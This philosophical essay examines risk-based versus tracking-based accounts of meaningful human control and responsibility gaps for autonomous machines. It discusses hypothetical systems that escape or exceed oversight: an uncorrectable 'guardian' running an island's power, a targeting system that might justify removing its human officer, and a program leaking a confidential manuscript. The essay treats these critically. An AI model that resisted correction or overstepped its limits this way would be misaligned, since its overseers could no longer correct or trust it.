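Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worried that autonomous systems would expose people to unacceptable risks and that nobody would be responsible for the harm these systems did. They hoped that one account of control would deal with both worries. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, treat them separately. They deny that machines create responsibility gaps and think the real problem is that some machines are too dangerous. On their view, a machine only has to behave as if it responded to moral reasons, well enough to keep the risk to other people morally acceptable.

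### The drunk driver and the sober driver

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks develop this proposal in their paper on artificial agents. They call the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them *moral control*, and want to stay neutral about exactly what it involves, though it is roughly Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. *Causal control* is performing an action or causing its consequences. An agent has a *control gap* if its causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have. A minimal agent, which cannot respond to moral considerations as such, ought to *emulate* moral control, and has a control gap if it doesn't do this well enough.

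Their main example is a drunk driver. Alcohol has made him worse at noticing what matters, such as a cyclist in front of him, and slower to act on it. When he gets into his car, he has less moral control than he should, and he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The definition describes his case awkwardly, because he lacks moral control but has plenty of causal control, since he steers the car and causes the crash.

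A sober driver also has an accident, because the sun was in her eyes. She was neither negligent nor reckless. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that, since she is not to blame, the risk she posed was acceptable, however terrible the accident. They generalise from the two drivers that an agent has a control gap if and only if the risks it poses to others are morally unacceptable for an agent of that type.

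A standard stated in terms of risk avoids using human beings as the measure of machines. A car has no judgment for alcohol to impair, but it can endanger people as much as a drunk driver can. The standard may also be stricter for the car, because we might forgive a driver for a human weakness but not a car for a similar flaw that its engineers could have removed. A control gap can also exist before anything goes wrong, as it does in the car that slows for a school-zone tag instead of for children.

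This answers the objection that machines track reasons only metaphorically by accepting it. A good flight simulator does not fly, but it literally tilts when a real aircraft would. In the same way, a machine can literally behave as a moral agent would without responding to any moral reason. This behaviour also does not have to justify blaming anyone, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks base human responsibility on something else.

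The step from blame to risk is less secure. Suppose the sober driver's brakes had a crack that no garage could have found. If they fail and she hits someone, she is blameless, but anyone who had known about the crack would have taken the car off the road. So it is unclear whether a risk is acceptable because it is small or because nobody could have known that it was large. The answer matters for machines that learn from data, since some of their flaws may escape every reasonable test. If only the knowable risk counts, a very dangerous machine may have no control gap. If the actual risk counts, a machine can have a control gap even though everyone involved did their best. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that this can happen, because they hold that a gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by the people behind it.

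A sober man who decides to run over his rival poses an unacceptable risk, even though he can recognise moral reasons and act on them. He therefore has a control gap if we define it by risk, but not if we define it by ability. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks ask a related question in a note, which is whether a machine with full moral agency might have a bad will. The two definitions are easier to reconcile for a machine that only emulates moral control, because it has no unused ability to do better.

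### Who has to close the gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a *duty of moral control*, a duty to avoid control gaps and to close any that exist. They call it a second-order obligation because it concerns being able to meet other obligations. A driver who has her eyes tested, for example, is making sure that she can meet her obligation not to hit pedestrians. As they acknowledge, van den Hoven had himself proposed a similar "meta-task responsibility" for information technology in 1998, twenty years before the tracking condition.

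Moral agents bear this duty for themselves, but for a machine it falls on the *enablers*, the people who make it possible for the machine to act. Designers, engineers and manufacturers determine how it is built, regulators decide whether and where people may use it, and governments look after the roads it drives on. Enablers differ from *operators*, who contribute directly to what a system does. In one of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to introduce crucial safety measures, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The operators on the shop floor have an excuse, since introducing these measures was not their job. The officers and managers are directly to blame for neglecting their duty, and indirectly for the injury.

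There are four ways to close a control gap. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot sometimes fails to stop for patients on crutches.

- **Moral agency.** Engineers could try to turn the robot into an agent that recognises moral reasons and acts on them.
- **Meaningful human control.** The hospital could give the robot an operator who understands how it works and how to influence it. The operator and the robot together would then emulate moral control better than the robot does alone.
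- **Safety engineering.** Engineers could limit the robot's speed, which would prevent some collisions, and fit soft bumpers, which would make the others less harmful.
- **Social control.** The hospital could keep the robot in service corridors, or a regulator could require a certificate before anyone used it near patients.

Securing moral agency and providing meaningful human control both increase the moral control that the robot has or emulates. Safety engineering and social control reduce how much moral control it needs by making it less dangerous. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the same methods work for companies. A builder might put radio tags in safety helmets so that a sensor at the site entrance can check for them, and a trading firm might use software that limits how much money its employees can risk.

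Meaningful human control is therefore only one way to keep people safe, and a robot that works alone in a locked tunnel may need little of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had also allowed designers to change a machine's surroundings, for instance by keeping cyclists off the road. But they counted a car on such a road as under control, whereas Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say it needs less control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's description is clearer, because keeping cyclists off the road doesn't make the car any better at responding to them.

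### Are there any responsibility gaps?

If machines did create responsibility gaps, making them safer would not close those gaps when accidents still happened. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that such gaps are impossible. A gap would exist only if an artificial agent did something for which blame was fitting but no human could be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So it must be possible to attribute the blame.

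Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases enablers are to blame, but people overlook them because they were nowhere near the scene. People also imagine a human in the machine's place. Sparrow, for example, observed that a person who had done what an autonomous weapon did would face a war-crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a young child is a better comparison, and people don't think blame is missing when a toddler breaks something.

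This explanation is more persuasive than the claim that the idea is incoherent. Suppose a child drowns in a public pool with no lifeguard. The parents may say that nobody was responsible for watching the pool and that somebody should have been. They mean that the town should have appointed someone, so they are not contradicting themselves. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reply that whoever neglected to appoint a lifeguard is indirectly to blame, and usually that would be right. But even if nobody had neglected a duty, the parents' complaint about the arrangement would still make sense.

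Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that people in this debate often talk past one another because they hold different theories of responsibility. Some think a person's capacities, such as control and knowledge, determine whether she is responsible. Others think responsibility depends on our practices of holding one another responsible. Of the seven writers they examined, none who held the second view believed in responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make responsibility depend on moral control, so they seem to share Sparrow's general approach but disagree with him about what follows from it.

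Oimann and Tollon also describe an argument of Himmelreich's that supports the move to risk. A commander may have no control over the particular harm her weapon causes, but she controls the *risk* of that harm when she decides to launch it, and that may be enough to make her responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects responsibility gaps for a different reason, arguing that AI tends to make too many people responsible, not too few. The duty of moral control could easily have this result, since it falls on engineers, manufacturers, regulators and governments at once.

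Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, is more willing to keep part of the old idea, which he replaces with two narrower concepts. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is arranged. If a car brakes too late because one of forty suppliers neglected its part of the software, and nobody can find out which, there is an epistemic gap that better records might close. If the car brakes too late because nobody gave it good enough sensors, there is a control misalignment. Better records will identify the people who made that decision, but they won't help the car to stop.

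Neither acceptable risk nor response to reasons covers everything that victims may lack. A bereaved family, for example, would get little comfort from learning that the risk had been acceptable. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how people make sense of what a machine has done to them, partly through attitudes such as resentment. When they cannot make sense of it, they can suffer a further "hermeneutic harm", whether or not there is a real gap in responsibility. *Find the Gap* locates the problem in a "vulnerability gap". Machines cannot feel the force of anyone's anger, and large organisations often shield their staff from the people they may have harmed.

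### How much risk is acceptable?

The word "acceptable" doesn't specify how much risk is allowed, just as the tracking condition left a parameter unspecified. The Scottish Law Commission's report on automated vehicles discusses three possible standards for a self-driving car. It could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through her own fault, or safer than the average driver. Another view was that all three were too low. The choice can matter a lot because the average includes people who drive drunk, so a car might be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than a careful one.

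Some critics took Veluwenkamp and Hindriks to mean that a machine is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be higher. This answers the objection but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. That threshold is still easier to debate than the tracking condition's parameters, because manufacturers and their critics can all count injuries per million kilometres.

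A single number would not be enough, however. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, including one wheelchair user, and that self-driving cars would injure 40, including 10 wheelchair users. Total injuries would fall by 60%, but the risk to wheelchair users would be ten times as great. The report rightly lists fairness in the distribution of risk as a separate issue. Whoever decides whether these cars are acceptable has to weigh moral reasons that do not appear in the total.

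Rare harms are also hard to measure. If a car has no fatal accident in *n* kilometres, and the risk is the same in each kilometre, we can be 95% confident that its fatal accident rate is below about 3/*n* per kilometre. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal accident. It would have to start again after a major change to the software, and the result would apply only to similar roads.

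An inspector therefore cannot rely on the car's record alone. She also has to find out what its behaviour depends on, which is how she would test for tracking. Such tests are useful even to someone who cares only about risk, although the car might turn out to be safe enough for another reason, such as a very low top speed.

### What "as if" requires

We cannot work out from risk alone how a moral agent would behave. Suppose a hospital's program must give a donated organ to one of two patients, who have the same chance of surviving with it and will both die without it. The expected number of deaths is the same whether the program chooses by lottery or by the patients' race, but a decent doctor could use only the lottery. A supporter of the risk standard could sensibly count discrimination as a harm in its own right, but then we have to know which moral reasons apply before we can list the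 risks.

Excessive caution raises a similar problem. A robot ambulance that never exceeds walking pace poses little danger to others on the road, but patients may die before it reaches the hospital. If the risk to the patients counts, someone has to decide how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for a faster journey. A good driver makes that judgment by responding to reasons on both sides, and a machine that emulated her moral control would have to speed up and slow down as those reasons changed.

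Emulated moral control is very close to tracking, if tracking only means covariation. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that partly autonomous machines must track the moral reasons and values that apply where they are used. They also say that an artificial agent may violate "first-order obligations", which is odd if the agent cannot respond to moral considerations. It would be better to say that the machine should do what a moral agent would be obliged to do in its place. But that still requires an account of those obligations, and people who disagree about them will disagree about whether the machine emulates moral control.

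The revision still changes how much of this kind of behaviour human control requires. The tracking condition always requires it, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks require only as much as the machine's risks make necessary. On their view, a lawnmower in a fenced garden needs to respond to almost no moral reasons, but a surgical robot or a program that decides who gets an organ must respond to more of them.

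### A safe machine that nobody directs

The guardian is a machine that runs an island's power supply and that nobody can switch off or redirect. It has no control gap, emulates moral control perfectly, and is probably safer than any human manager. On this standard, its engineers have done everything the duty of moral control requires, even though the islanders still do not control their power supply.

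Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can answer that they never promised human control, which is only one of their four ways to close a gap. That answer is consistent, but it means they value human control only for its effect on safety. The difference may seldom matter for ordinary machines, because a machine that nobody can correct will keep making the same mistakes. But suppose a targeting system made fewer errors without an officer than with one, because tired officers sometimes overruled it when it was right. Unless something else made the risk unacceptable, the acceptable-risk standard would give no reason to keep the officer and might favour removing him. Article 36 wanted a human to start each attack partly because it thought the law requires human moral agency, which a lower error rate would not provide.

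They could instead count being subject to an unalterable machine as a harm, as many people would, and say that the guardian imposes it on everyone. But if "risk" covers everything that anyone could object to in a machine, we say little more than that the machine is morally acceptable when we call its risk acceptable. Veluwenkamp's later notion of control misalignment may be more useful, since he connects it with "the right distribution of control". Control over the guardian seems badly distributed even though the machine is safe. But to apply this notion we would need a view about who ought to have control, which a measure of risk does not provide.

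*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) still holds that automated systems must meet both the tracking and the tracing condition. It combines questionnaires with measures of driving behaviour to compare two ways of sharing control. In one, the driver and the automation steer together by applying force to the wheel. In the other, the driver takes full control whenever she applies force to the wheel, and the automation resumes control when she stops. This comparison can show how the driver experiences her control over the car, but not how much risk the car poses to a cyclist beside it.

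Baum and colleagues combine the two approaches. They agree that the task is to close control gaps by building systems with an acceptable level of risk, rather than to find someone to blame. But they keep tracking as a way to do this, because checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many actions, as when the professor's program turned away her students. The same program might forward a confidential, unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a good reason to see it, and so spread it far more widely than she would allow.

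Baum and colleagues combine tracking with other safeguards. Developers can train the program to follow her written agenda, restrict the tools it may use, and add outside monitors that hand a decision back to her. These restrictions resemble Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's safety barriers. The main difference is that Baum and colleagues give a particular person the job of setting and revising the program's aims, which nobody can do for the guardian.

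Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, also ask more of the professor when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call a harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented an accident, for which nobody is to blame. Baum and colleagues do not make the professor's responsibility depend on fault, so the professor would still owe an explanation to the people whose manuscript the program leaked.
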